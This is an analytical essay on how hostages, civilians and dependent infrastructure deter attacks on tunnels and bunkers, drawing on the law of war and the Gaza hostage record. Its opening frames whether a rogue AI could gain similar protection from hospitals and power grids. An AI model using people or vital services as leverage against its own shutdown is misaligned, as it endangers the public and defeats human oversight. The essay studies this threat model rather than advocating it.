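# Hostages, civilians and vital infrastructure as protection for underground strongholds, and whether they could protect a rogue AI

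## What hostages, civilians and infrastructure change for an attacker

In May 1995, NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot of the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The Bosnian Serbs seized United Nations peacekeepers and held some of them at sites that NATO might bomb next, including ammunition bunkers. NATO broke off the strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the episode in *Rule 97. Human Shields*, a chapter of its study of the customary law of war.

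Armies have long used captives, civilians and civilian buildings as protection. In *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt cites cases from the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War, and notes that the military calls the tactic "counter-targeting". It matters a good deal around an underground stronghold, a defended position in tunnels, bunkers or basements that attackers cannot easily see into or destroy from above. Destroying one from the air takes large bombs, which kill people nearby, and the usual alternative is to send in soldiers.

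A newer question is whether a rogue AI (an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users) could gain similar protection from the hospitals, power grids and cities that share its site or depend on it. The closest evidence comes from wars. The relevant outcome in each case is the protective effect, meaning any delay, change of method or cancellation of an attack caused by the presence of protected people or facilities.

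### Hostages, shields and co-location

A hostage is a person whom captors hold under threat of death or harm to force someone else to act or hold back. A human shield is a civilian or other protected person whose presence a force uses to keep an attacker off a military target. The danger to a shield comes from the attacker's own bombs rather than from a captor, and the force using the shield need not threaten anyone. The peacekeepers at the bunkers were arguably both hostages and shields, and so is a captive whom fighters keep in the tunnel where they live.

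The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Human Shields* distinguishes "active" shielding, in which a force moves civilians to a military target, from "passive" shielding, in which it moves the target to the civilians. The war in Gaza has produced allegations of both. According to *“Active” Human Shielding and the Law of Armed Conflict*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, most of Hamas's shielding has been passive, while a number of reports describe Israeli soldiers making Palestinian civilians search buildings for booby traps. The Israeli military says its orders forbid this and has opened criminal investigations.

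Co-location means that a possible target is near people or facilities that an attack on it would harm. Under the ICRC's definition, it becomes shielding only when someone does it deliberately to prevent an attack. A city that has grown up around an old barracks is therefore not a shield in the legal sense, although bombing the barracks would still kill people living nearby. Intent determines who is to blame, but the attacker's practical problem is much the same either way. Functional dependence is different from both co-location and shielding. It means that a hospital, grid or other service relies on a computer system, so stopping the system harms people however far away they are.

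### Law, political cost and practical limits

Protected people can affect an attack by three routes, which are easy to run together because they often operate at the same time.

The law is one constraint on an attacker. A commander who expects an attack to cause excessive civilian deaths has a duty not to launch it, and military lawyers may stop him if he tries.

An attacker's own moral or political concerns can also restrain it. The legal blog post *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (Dorf on Law, 2014) argues that many countries would hold back for moral or public-relations reasons even if the law let them kill unlimited numbers of shields. GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, lists the local population, voters at home and foreign governments as audiences an attacker has to consider. An article in Lawfare argues that Hamas, knowing it could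 not win by conventional means, built its strategy around doing Israel political and diplomatic damage. If that is right, civilian deaths can serve a force's strategy even when the shields gave it no protection.

Finally, civilians and hostages can limit an attacker in practice. A crowd on a bridge physically stops a column of infantry. According to ICRC guidance reproduced by Just Security, an online forum on national security law, it seldom stops artillery or aircraft. An army that wants hostages back alive cannot use weapons that would collapse the tunnel where they are held. GCSP adds that an attacker who gives up a strike may need more effort to deal with the target and expose his troops to more risk.

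The effect of the practical route is hard to isolate underground, because thirty metres of earth will delay an attacker whether or not anyone lives on top of it. If an army waits outside a bunker for weeks, only the part of the wait not caused by the bunker itself counts as a protective effect of hostages, civilians or infrastructure.

### The law of attack

The main legal texts are the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 and the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, which is one reason the Pentagon's manual on the law of war gets a lot of attention.

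Under the first rule, distinction, attackers may strike only military objectives (Article 52). An object counts as one if its nature, location, or current or planned use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tunnel full of fighters easily meets this definition. The apartment block above it is a harder case, though an attacker may argue that its location or use makes it a target too. If that argument fails, the block remains a civilian object, and any damage to it counts as harm from the strike on the tunnel.

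Article 51's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage he anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker expected, so a strike that kills more people than anyone foresaw is not unlawful for that reason alone. The drafters gave no number and no formula for weighing lives against military gains, so two honest commanders can disagree about the same strike.

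Article 57 adds precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. They must call off an attack once excessive harm becomes apparent. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Article 58 requires defenders, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military objectives and to keep those objectives out of densely populated areas.

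Article 34 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans hostage-taking, which is a crime in both civil wars and wars between states, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2025 Symposium* (2025) points out. Article 28 of the Convention forbids using a protected person's presence to make a place immune from attack. Article 51 of the Protocol extends that ban to civilians in general and to directing their movements for this purpose. Under the same article, the attacker keeps all his obligations towards the civilians even if the defender breaks these rules.

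Hospitals have stronger protection. Under *Article 19* of the Fourth Geneva Convention (ICRC, 1949), a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may act only if the hospital's users ignore it. Treating wounded soldiers and storing small arms taken from them are not harmful acts, but running a command post in the basement is. Patients who remain in a hospital after it loses its protection still count as civilians under the proportionality rule.

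Different rules protect other kinds of infrastructure. Article 54 protects drinking water and food supplies and bans starving civilians as a method of warfare, which restricts what an army may do if it besieges a stronghold instead of assaulting it. A separate article covers nuclear power stations, dams and dykes. Everything else falls under the general rules, which are difficult to apply because city services depend on one another. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflict in 2019* (2019) describes "a complex web of interconnected urban infrastructure". An estimate of civilian harm that covers only the blast area will miss the people who lose water or electricity a few streets away.

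### How much a shield's death counts

The Protocol has no provision for giving human shields less weight than other civilians. Several lawyers and at least two governments have nonetheless looked for a legal basis for doing so, and the US Department of Defense has publicly changed its position on the question.

When the US Department of Defense issued its Law of War Manual in June 2015, the text appeared to say that harm to human shields could never make an attack disproportionate, however great the harm and however small the gain. The legal scholar Adil Haque, who recounts the dispute in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*, read this as covering volunteers, people forced to be shields and people who did not know they were being used. He objected within ten days, and Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, defended the Manual. By Haque's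 account, Dunlap argued that defenders would stop using involuntary shields if attackers disregarded harm to them.

The incentive argument has two weaknesses. First, if attackers would hold back anyway for political reasons, as the writer at Dorf on Law expects, shielding would remain useful whatever the legal rule. Second, Haque argues from the text of the proportionality rule that only concrete and direct military advantages count, which excludes the hope of deterring future defenders from using shields.

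In December 2016 the Department revised the Manual, removing the passages that exempted commanders from counting civilians in or near military objectives. A critic of the old text welcomed the deletion in Just Security. Defence Online (2016) reported that, under the new position, human shields are generally civilians and the rule against excessive harm protects them. The revised text also called for "feasible precautions" to reduce the risk to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

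The 2016 text still let an attacker partly discount harm to voluntary shields, by counting the defender's responsibility for using them as a factor in deciding whether that harm was excessive. Haque replied that the defender's responsibility for using the shields does not reduce the attacker's responsibility for killing them. The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the defender's wrongdoing changes neither.

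Britain's manual contains a similar sentence, under which the enemy's unlawful conduct may count in judging proportionality. Lawyers often cite it to argue that an attacker may give less weight to harm to civilians whom the enemy has unlawfully used as shields. Haque traces the wording to A. P. V. Rogers, the manual's general editor, who had been writing about what a tribunal should weigh after an attack. A tribunal's leniency about a past attack does not by itself permit commanders to give those civilians less weight when planning a new one.

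Amnon Rubinstein and Yaniv Roznai went further in a 2011 article, which Dorf on Law summarises. They proposed leaving voluntary human shields out of the proportionality count altogether, arguing that such people have joined the fight. The ICRC accepts that only for volunteers who physically obstruct an attack. Just Security notes that Schmitt criticised the ICRC's position and Nils Melzer defended it. The dispute has limited practical effect, because an attacker can rarely know why a civilian is standing near a target, and is even less likely to know why someone is in a basement.

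In a moral version of this argument, which Boston Review sets out in connection with Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, the side that uses shields is responsible for their deaths, so the other side need not weigh those deaths. Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini hypothesize, in a passage quoted by Just Security, that powerful states use the phrase "human shield" to legitimize their killing of civilians. Haque has much the better case on the treaty text, at least for people who never chose to be shields, but the text doesn't determine how attackers weigh such people in practice.

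The Department revised the Manual again in July 2023, its third update according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to verify targets. They may still attack in good faith despite some doubt, but being a man of military age is no longer enough to make someone a target. The two main changes mean that attackers can treat fewer people near a target as fighters, so more count as civilians, but the weight given to each shield's death stays the same. Dunlap again dissented in *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), calling the presumption a mistake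 that could imperil civilians and warfighters alike.

### Civilian casualty thresholds

"Excessive" is too vague for a targeting cell to apply many times a day, so armed forces have sometimes expressed it as a number, called a civilian casualty threshold. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike would kill from the weapon, the building, the time of day and what they know of who is inside. If the estimate is below the threshold, a local commander can approve the strike. Strikes above it are refused or need approval from a senior headquarters or a minister.

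Governments and senior commanders set these numbers, usually in secret, as part of the rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. Those who set the numbers can change them quickly. Israel loosened its limits at the start of the Gaza war in October 2023, and during the battle for Mosul the US military let commanders nearer the fighting approve more strikes.

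The legal test is whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military gain, so a strike that falls below the casualty threshold is still unlawful if the target is too trivial to justify them. The casualty estimate is also least reliable for underground strongholds, because planners can count the apartments above a tunnel far more easily than the people inside it.

A government can shrink the offices that produce and check such estimates without changing the law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns on these issues, accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of systematically weakening civilian protection by removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. According to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's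 center for protecting civilians has shed most of its employees and abandoned a database of records, and it has been building an AI assistant meant to speed up the work.

### A decision rule

A simple inequality helps to keep these influences apart. The attacker strikes if

pV − S − wC > B

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and V is the value to the attacker of destroying the target. S is the attacker's own losses, C is the expected harm to protected people, and w is the weight the attacker gives to that harm. B is the value of the best alternative, such as a siege or a deal.

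If p = 0.5, V = 100, S = 10, C = 20 and B = 10, the attack is worth 50 − 10 − 20w, or 40 − 20w, and the alternative is worth 10. The two are equal at w = 1.5, and the attacker holds back if w is higher. These numbers and their units are invented for illustration. The rule describes an attacker's choices but doesn't justify them, since an attacker with w = 0 also fits the rule and may be committing war crimes.

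The political route changes w, while practical limits change p and S. If the stronghold is deep enough to cut p from 0.5 to 0.3, the attacker already holds back once w exceeds 0.5, with the same 20 units of harm at stake. An outside observer might attribute this restraint to the civilians when it came mostly from the depth of the tunnel. The dispute over discounting can be expressed through C. An attacker who counts each shield at half weight behaves as if C were 10 and keeps attacking until w reaches 3.

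Law fits the inequality less neatly because it is meant to prohibit some attacks outright. A commander who obeys it refuses a disproportionate attack whatever his own value of w. A casualty threshold works the same way. If the limit is 15 expected deaths and the estimate is 20, an officer bound by that limit cannot approve the strike, even if the inequality favours it.

Suppose that, instead of holding back, the attacker could send in a ground raid with the same chance of success, which would bring 25 in losses of his own and 5 in civilian harm. The raid is then worth 25 − 5w.

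| Weight w | Air strike | Ground raid | Siege or deal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 10 | Air strike |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 10 | Ground raid |
| 4 | −40 | 5 | 10 | Siege or deal |

The attacker's best option is the air strike when w is below 1, the raid when w is between 1 and 3, and the alternative when w is above 3. In the middle range, the protected people don't save the stronghold, but they make a raid preferable to an air strike, which shifts some of the harm to the attacker's soldiers.

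B usually involves some civilian harm too, since a siege starves the same people a bomb would have killed, and a full account would subtract that harm from B using the same w. The weight w can also differ between groups. A government may care far more about twenty of its own citizens in a tunnel than about twenty strangers in the building above, in which case wC splits into separately weighted terms for the hostages and the residents.

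## Hostages held in Gaza's tunnels

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and carried off 251. Of these, 207 were alive when militants took them and 44 were already dead, according to the final tally in The Sun (Malaysia)'s *All 251 Gaza hostages from 2023 Hamas attack now accounted for* (2026). The captors held many of the living hostages in tunnels, including complexes that Hamas commanders also used, and others in apartments.

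Israel wanted both to destroy the tunnels and to get the captives back, and these aims conflicted wherever a captive might be underground. Because 216 of the 251 captives were Israeli citizens, Israel had an unusually strong reason to spare them, even though they were few. If hostages can protect an underground stronghold anywhere, they should have protected the tunnels in Gaza.

### Areas closed to strikes

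Israel waited almost three weeks before sending its main ground force into Gaza. Jewish Virtual Library gives the talks to free hostages as one of several reasons for the delay, since Hamas might stop negotiating once the invasion began. It also lists the need to train reservists, Israel's wish to keep bombing Hamas's infrastructure, an American request for time to deploy air defences, and pressure to let civilians leave the north.

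At first, the Israeli air force showed little restraint for the hostages' sake. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli news site Local Call, draws on interviews with 15 officers from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Some described dozens of strikes in which the army bombed the homes of suspected kidnappers without knowing whether captives were inside. These strikes continued for about two weeks. By then, the intelligence had improved, and the army's hostage headquarters was sending the Gaza Division many more "no-strike zones", places where it suspected that captives were present.

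Accounts differ on how much suspicion it took to stop a strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says in its *Summary of the Investigation Into the Circumstances of the Deaths* of three hostages that it never struck areas with "indications or suspicions" of hostages. Six of the officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call described a looser rule, in force for at least the first six months. Commanders called off a strike if they had definite intelligence that a hostage was there, but they did not have to rule the possibility out, and they routinely approved strikes when the intelligence was unclear. *War in Gaza led to deaths of more than 3 dozen hostages*, a New York Times analysis (Odenheimer, Bergman and Sobelman, 2025), likewise reports that the air force could strike if it had no clear indication of a hostage's location. The looser version is more credible because two groups of reporters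 heard it from insiders and it fits the deaths described below.

Estimates of how many strikes the army gave up are rough. IDF sources spoke of "dozens" in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF's Gaza op after November 2023 harmed hostages* (December 2024). By May 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz was reporting "hundreds", according to Daily Sabah's *Israeli ops killed at least 20 hostages in Gaza, report says*. Haaretz added that the army allowed strikes beyond a "safe distance" of several hundred metres from a suspected hostage. The army had an interest in appearing careful, and both figures may include strikes that it only postponed.

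The largest area that hostages may have protected is Deir al-Balah, a town in central Gaza. All Israel News' *With hostage talks still stalled, IDF starts first ground operations* reports that the IDF had stayed out of the town because it feared for captives there, and that the local Hamas battalion was relatively intact in July 2025. Long War Journal's *IDF gears up for expanded operation in Gaza’s Deir al Balah* (2025) reports that the IDF had never controlled the town or its neighbours in 21 months of war.

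The army had not stayed out of Deir al-Balah altogether, however. Using the army's past statements, The Jerusalem Post listed airstrikes on the town on 11 dates from November 2023 onwards, and two ground incursions by the 98th Division in June and August 2024. The army did avoid a long occupation, but hostages were not the only reason to do so. The Irish Times' *Israel’s decision to expand war in Gaza amid ceasefire talks surprises many* (2025) cites military assessments that fully targeting the town and two nearby refugee camps would take at least two divisions and several months. The town also held tens of thousands of displaced people, a hospital and the relocated offices of United Nations agencies. On 21 July 2025 Israeli tanks entered its southern and eastern districts, although Israeli sources said the IDF still believed some hostages might be there.

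### Searches, pauses and people left alive

The hostages more often changed how soldiers operated than whether they attacked. In Ynet's *Inside Khan Younis hostage extraction*, from August 2024, IDF officials recalled that the 98th Division had faced a dilemma in March 2024 over whether to destroy tunnels in the city that might hold hostages. Because the tunnels formed one connected network, a captive could be far from the shaft that soldiers had found. The officials said that troops therefore checked passages instead of automatically blowing them up, and often changed their direction of attack on the slightest suspicion that live hostages were in the sector.

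These checks did not stop the demolitions. An IDF spokesman quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *IDF believes some hostages in Gaza may never be found* said the same division had destroyed more than 100 kilometres of tunnel by late July 2024. The searches must have taken time and exposed soldiers to booby traps, but nobody has published an estimate of how much faster the work would have gone without hostages.

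The army tightened its rules after captors killed six hostages near advancing troops in August 2024. A senior intelligence officer told The Jerusalem Post that it banned operations in an area unless commanders had up-to-date intelligence on whether hostages were there, whereas older intelligence had previously been enough. This partly closed the gap that the officers had described to +972 and Local Call, in which the army treated a lack of information about hostages as permission to go ahead.

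In September 2025, during Israel's offensive in Gaza City, the broadcaster N12 reported that the army had paused some underground operations because it suspected that hostages were in the tunnels. The Jerusalem Post, which relayed the report, also quoted a statement from Hamas's armed wing that the captives were "scattered within the neighborhoods of Gaza City". This vague wording helped Hamas because it gave Israel reason to suspect every tunnel in the city without revealing where to send a rescue team. Hamas still gained only a partial pause, and the offensive above ground continued.

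After the last hostage had come home, the senior intelligence officer disclosed that the IDF had also sometimes avoided killing militants who knew where captives were, either to keep collecting intelligence from them or to preserve the chance of a rescue. This protection depended on what a militant knew, so a stronghold lost it when he left. The case of Elad Katzir, a hostage whose body the army recovered in April 2024, shows why planners might have worried about killing such militants. The army believed that only his captors had known where he was held, and it had killed all of them.

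Early in the war, some Israeli officials feared that the same reasoning would keep Israel from attacking Hamas's leaders Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif. Israel eventually killed both. The officer did not say how many militants the army had left alive or for how long.

According to Israel National News, the journalist Avishai Grinzaig reported that the Israeli army marked some zones in southern Gaza as "protected compounds" because it assumed that hostages were inside, and neither bombed nor entered them. He reported that Hamas fighters noticed, used the zones as bases for attacks on Israeli troops and returned to them unharmed. He estimated that attacks from one such area killed about 12 soldiers and that the area held a single hostage.

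No independent confirmation of the figure has surfaced. Israel National News repeated it in a shorter notice without new evidence, and the military censor's clearance of the story doesn't show that it is accurate. If Grinzaig is right, one captive gave a group of fighters near-immunity from attack in the area around him. Sparing the area would still have meant a net loss of fewer than 12 lives, because soldiers would probably have died storming it too.

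### Hostages killed by strikes and captors

On 10 November 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the tunnel complex from which Ahmed Ghandour commanded Hamas's brigade in northern Gaza, killing him. A month later, Israeli troops searching the site found the bodies of three hostages: two soldiers, Nik Beizer and Ron Sherman, and Elia Toledano, whom gunmen had taken from a music festival. IDF investigators concluded that all three had very probably died from a "byproduct" of the strike. +972 and Local Call reported that this byproduct was carbon monoxide, which bunker-busting bombs release and which can kill people in a tunnel hundreds of metres from the blast.

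The IDF maintains that it had no information about hostages in the complex and some information that they were elsewhere. Three security sources told +972 and Local Call that the Shin Bet had ambiguous intelligence suggesting a "medium likelihood" of hostages at the site. One source said that the planners had assumed these hostages were already dead, and might have acted differently if Ghandour had been less important. In terms of the decision rule, the target's value was high and the planners had discounted the expected harm almost to nothing.

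Nine days before the strike, Sherman's mother had received an image of a Hamas flyer with her son's photograph and a warning that bombing Hamas's leaders would affect the captives' fate. An officer told her it was only psychological warfare. The flyer contained no location, so it gave planners no reason to spare one tunnel rather than another. Hostages can protect a tunnel only if the attacker knows or suspects they are there, but if he knows exactly where they are, he can try to rescue them.

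The same ignorance led to the deaths of six hostages in Khan Younis. On 14 February 2024 the air force struck senior Hamas commanders there without knowing that the hostages were in a tunnel nearby. According to Ynet's *6 hostages likely executed in response to IDF airstrike, investigation finds*, IDF investigators believed that the guards had probably shot the hostages in response to the strike. Six militants in the tunnel had no gunshot wounds and had apparently died from toxic gases. Military sources later admitted to The Jerusalem Post that the airstrikes would have killed the hostages if the guards had not. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said that the army would not have carried out the strike if it had known the hostages were there. His claim is self-serving, but it agrees with what even the army's critics report about cases where the army had definite intelligence.

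Another six hostages died in Rafah that August, despite greater caution. The IDF (2024) put the likelihood of hostages being in the Tel al-Sultan district at medium to low, but ordered troops to act as if some were there. The Jerusalem Post reported that this estimate was partly based on intelligence that most hostages had left with the fleeing civilians.

On 27 August, soldiers found Qaid Farhan Alkadi alone in an underground compound. They had no intelligence that he was there, and halted operations for 24 hours to reassess. Around 29 August, guards shot six other hostages in a tunnel about a kilometre away. Troops found the shaft the next day and the bodies on 31 August. The IDF concluded that its activity, "although gradual and cautious", had a "circumstantial influence" on the guards' decision to kill them. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF probe*, the army believes the guards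 decided to execute the hostages when they saw Israeli forces approaching.

In an internal document, which Reuters reported and Ynet described, Hamas warned that any Israeli rescue attempt would lead to the hostages' "neutralization". Under such orders, a ground raid may be no safer for the hostages than an airstrike, because a guard can shoot the hostage he is holding.

Forensic traces showed that Sinwar had been in the Rafah tunnel at some point, and The Times of Israel mentions reports that the six hostages had served as human shields for him. The IDF could not confirm that they were there at the same time as him. US and Israeli officials had also suggested that Hamas's leaders might surround themselves with hostages, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Three hostages were likely killed in November by Israeli strike, IDF Says*. Ghandour was killed even though his complex contained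 hostages.

Ground troops could also fail to recognize a hostage. In December 2023, soldiers in Gaza City shot three hostages who had escaped or been abandoned, one of them carrying a makeshift white flag. An IDF official quoted by DW said the shooting broke the rules of engagement. The hostage headquarters then changed how it trained soldiers for such encounters.

Of the 207 people taken alive, 41 died in captivity. Odenheimer and colleagues examined 41 deaths in March 2025, using forensic reports and military investigations. Captors executed seven hostages as soldiers drew near, airstrikes killed four, soldiers shot three by mistake, and one died in crossfire. The other 26 deaths had no established cause.

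The figure of seven executions almost certainly understates how many deaths nearby operations led to. Six of the seven were the Rafah killings, so the figure can include at most one of the six hostages from Khan Younis. Adding the Khan Younis group to the 15 deaths with an established cause gives 20 or 21. Haaretz similarly counted 20 hostages who died either directly from Israeli operations or at the hands of captors reacting to them, and 54 whom such operations had put at risk. Neither count is final, since most of the remaining deaths are still unexplained. Nitzan Alon, the retired general who had run the hostage headquarters, told Barnea in *Ex-IDF hostage czar* that Israeli fire had killed most of the captives who died in Jabaliya, in northern Gaza, because of gaps in intelligence.

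### Rescues and negotiated releases

Of the 207 hostages taken alive, 166 survived. ABC News' *Negotiations so far more effective than rescues in bringing Israeli hostages home* reports that 105 were released in the truce of November 2023. The names in Ynet's *From 2014 to 2026* include 28 released in the truce of early 2025, not counting two men whom Hamas had held since before the war. Another 20 were released under the ceasefire of October 2025, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. The Sun (Malaysia) reports that military operations freed eight and that five were released outside these truces.

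| How they came back | Living hostages |
|---|---|
| Truce of November 2023 | 105 |
| Truce of early 2025 | 28 |
| Ceasefire of October 2025 | 20 |
| Releases outside the truces | 5 |
| Military rescues | 8 |
| Total | 166 |

Negotiated truces freed 153 people, 19 times as many as rescues did. The other five were four women whom Hamas released in October 2023 and Edan Alexander, an Israeli-American soldier whom it released in May 2025 as a gesture to President Trump.

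The rescues are weak evidence that an army can take hostages out of a defended tunnel. Soldiers freed Ori Megidish in Gaza City in October 2023, two men from an apartment in Rafah in February 2024, and four people from two apartments in Nuseirat that June. Alkadi is the only rescued hostage reported to have been in a tunnel, and soldiers found him alone. The Nuseirat raid killed at least 274 Palestinians and an Israeli commando, according to ABC News' *'Ultimate surprise'*, so Israel's care for the hostages did not extend to the people living around them.

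The senior intelligence officer told The Jerusalem Post that captors moved living hostages often and might kill them during a raid. Planners called off many operations when circumstances or intelligence changed. In other cases troops reached the right address and found nobody there. An attempt to rescue Sahar Baruch failed, and the IDF estimates that his captors murdered him on 8 December 2023. The dead were easier to recover, because a raid could not endanger them and captors could not march them to another tunnel. Military operations brought back 50 bodies.

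### The dispute over military pressure

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, maintained throughout the war that only continued military pressure would make Hamas release the hostages. His opponents, including many of the hostages' families, argued that the longer the war lasted, the more captives would die. If military pressure does bring hostages home, an attacker who values their lives has a reason to attack harder, so holding them protects a stronghold less.

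Supporters of military pressure could cite the first truce, in which Hamas agreed to release 105 people a month after Israel's ground invasion began in late October 2023. The Jerusalem Post's December 2024 analysis accepts that this part of the campaign worked, but argues that the later invasions of Khan Younis and Rafah led to the deaths of dozens of hostages without producing a deal.

The analysis overstated the deaths. It counted 88 hostages returned alive by then, apparently leaving out the freed foreign nationals, when the real figure was 117. It also counted people who were already dead on 7 October as having died since. It therefore attributed close to 100 killings to Hamas, but the final count of deaths in captivity from all causes is 41. The basic objection still holds, because the Khan Younis and Rafah groups alone account for 12 of the 41.

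Yoav Gallant, the defence minister until November 2024, came to share part of the critics' view. In December 2023 he said that Hamas was showing signs of breaking, according to The Times of Israel's *2 troops seriously hurt in failed Gaza hostage rescue*. Early in 2025 he said that Israel could have brought home more hostages sooner and with fewer concessions. Israel and Hamas had come close to a deal in July 2024 and signed a largely similar one about five months after the talks collapsed. The guards in Rafah shot their six captives during those months. Netanyahu blamed Hamas for the failure to agree earlier. If Hamas would have refused the July terms whatever Israel did, he could not have avoided the delay.

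The dispute continued after the second truce broke down in March 2025. An Israeli source quoted by Middle East Eye said of pressure, "We've been trying that for 19 months. It doesn't work." The source thought Hamas had no reason to release the captives because it expected Israel to kill its members either way. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, judged that domestic politics and ideology drove Israel's late operations more than any realistic plan to free hostages. In September 2025, President Trump said that the Gaza City offensive might put hostages at greater risk or might free them. Within a month, Hamas had agreed to release all the living captives.

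The two camps were partly arguing about different things. Fighting near a captive clearly endangered him, and the IDF reached the same conclusion in its own investigations of Khan Younis and Rafah. Whether the wider campaign pushed Hamas's leaders into making deals is much harder to establish, because the evidence is mostly the order of events. Two of the three truces came after major offensives, but all three also gave Hamas things it wanted, including a halt to the fighting and the release of Palestinian prisoners.

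### After the last living hostages left

The ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, and Hamas released the last 20 living hostages that month under its terms. In principle, comparing Israel's actions before and after the release can test whether the hostages had been deterring it from attacking the tunnels. If they had, Israel should have been freer to attack once they were released.

The ceasefire largely spoils the test because the agreement that returned the hostages also stopped the offensive. Attacks on tunnels could therefore have fallen sharply even if the hostages had been protecting every one of them. The agreement also divided Gaza between Israeli forces and Hamas along the "Yellow Line". On the Israeli side, engineers could search and demolish tunnels without first fighting for the ground, so a rise in demolitions there might come from secure control of the territory rather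 than from the hostages' absence.

Israel also still had 28 hostages' bodies to recover, and Hamas returned 27 of them over two months. The last was that of Ran Gvili, a police officer killed on 7 October. The operation that found him began on 25 January 2026, according to the IDF's *Operation Returning Home* (2026). Troops searched near the Yellow Line in northern Gaza after the interrogation of an Islamic Jihad official produced new information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hamas had accused Israel of obstructing searches in areas under Israeli control, while Israel accused Hamas of delay. An army searching for a body still has a reason to dig carefully, but it no longer has to fear that a guard will shoot the hostage.

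The first weeks of the war offer a cleaner comparison, because the army and its enemy stayed the same and no ceasefire intervened. The army bombed suspected kidnappers' homes for about two weeks and stopped when it had better intelligence and many more no-strike zones. The evidence comes from a few anonymous officers, but it suggests that hostages began to restrain the air force only once it had some idea where they were.

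Hamas got its longest pauses by trading hostages. Suspicion that a captive was present closed a compound, held up a search or stopped work in some of Gaza City's tunnels, but the truces Hamas obtained for releasing captives halted the offensive across the whole territory. The first truce ran from 24 November to 1 December 2023 and, according to the Israeli think tank JISS, left Israeli forces in the areas they had already taken. Each exchange left Hamas with fewer hostages, and after October 2025 it had no living ones to trade.

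## Civilians and hospitals above tunnels in Gaza and bunkers in Beirut

In Gaza, the number of people at risk did not determine how much protection they gave the tunnels. The Israeli air force avoided bombing some areas for fear of killing Israeli captives, of whom there were never more than 251. About two million Palestinians lived in the territory, many directly above tunnels, but their presence restrained the army far less, and after 7 October 2023 the army loosened the limits that had protected them.

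### How many civilian deaths officers could accept

In Gaza's earlier wars, officers approved most strikes only after determining that no civilians would die. They sometimes accepted up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. These figures come from a December 2024 New York Times investigation, summarised in Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and other sources, over 25 of whom had helped approve strikes. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told The Washington Post that the norm in 2014 was stricter, at one civilian for one high-level militant.

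At 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, senior commanders let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The order also allowed such strikes on low-ranking fighters, whom the army had not treated as important targets before. The next evening, another order capped the number of civilians endangered at 500 a day, and two days later the army dropped the cap. IDF sources told the Times the cap had been a precaution, but Michael Schmitt thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota.

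Other reporters published similar figures. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, according to *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024). An AI system called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 possible targets, and the army often bombed these men at home with unguided bombs because it did not consider them worth expensive ones. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, gave The Washington Post a figure of about 15. Some officers may have spoken to more than one of these organisations, so the accounts may not be fully independent.

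The reported numbers were much higher for senior commanders. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* repeats +972's finding that the army several times approved the killing of more than 100 civilians to kill one battalion or brigade commander. Dawn quotes an intelligence source on a strike on 2 December 2023 against the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion: "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

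The IDF (2025) rejects much of this. It says the numbers only determine how senior an officer must approve a strike, and that every commander must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. It had earlier told the Guardian that it makes no categorical assessments of acceptable harm. It also says it never authorized an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander".

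That denial does not rule out strikes on a commander together with his men and his tunnel, and the IDF acknowledges attacking senior figures in those circumstances despite the risk of multiple casualties. A commander in an underground headquarters usually has both around him. The army and its critics may therefore disagree less about the numbers in strikes on underground strongholds than about how to describe the target.

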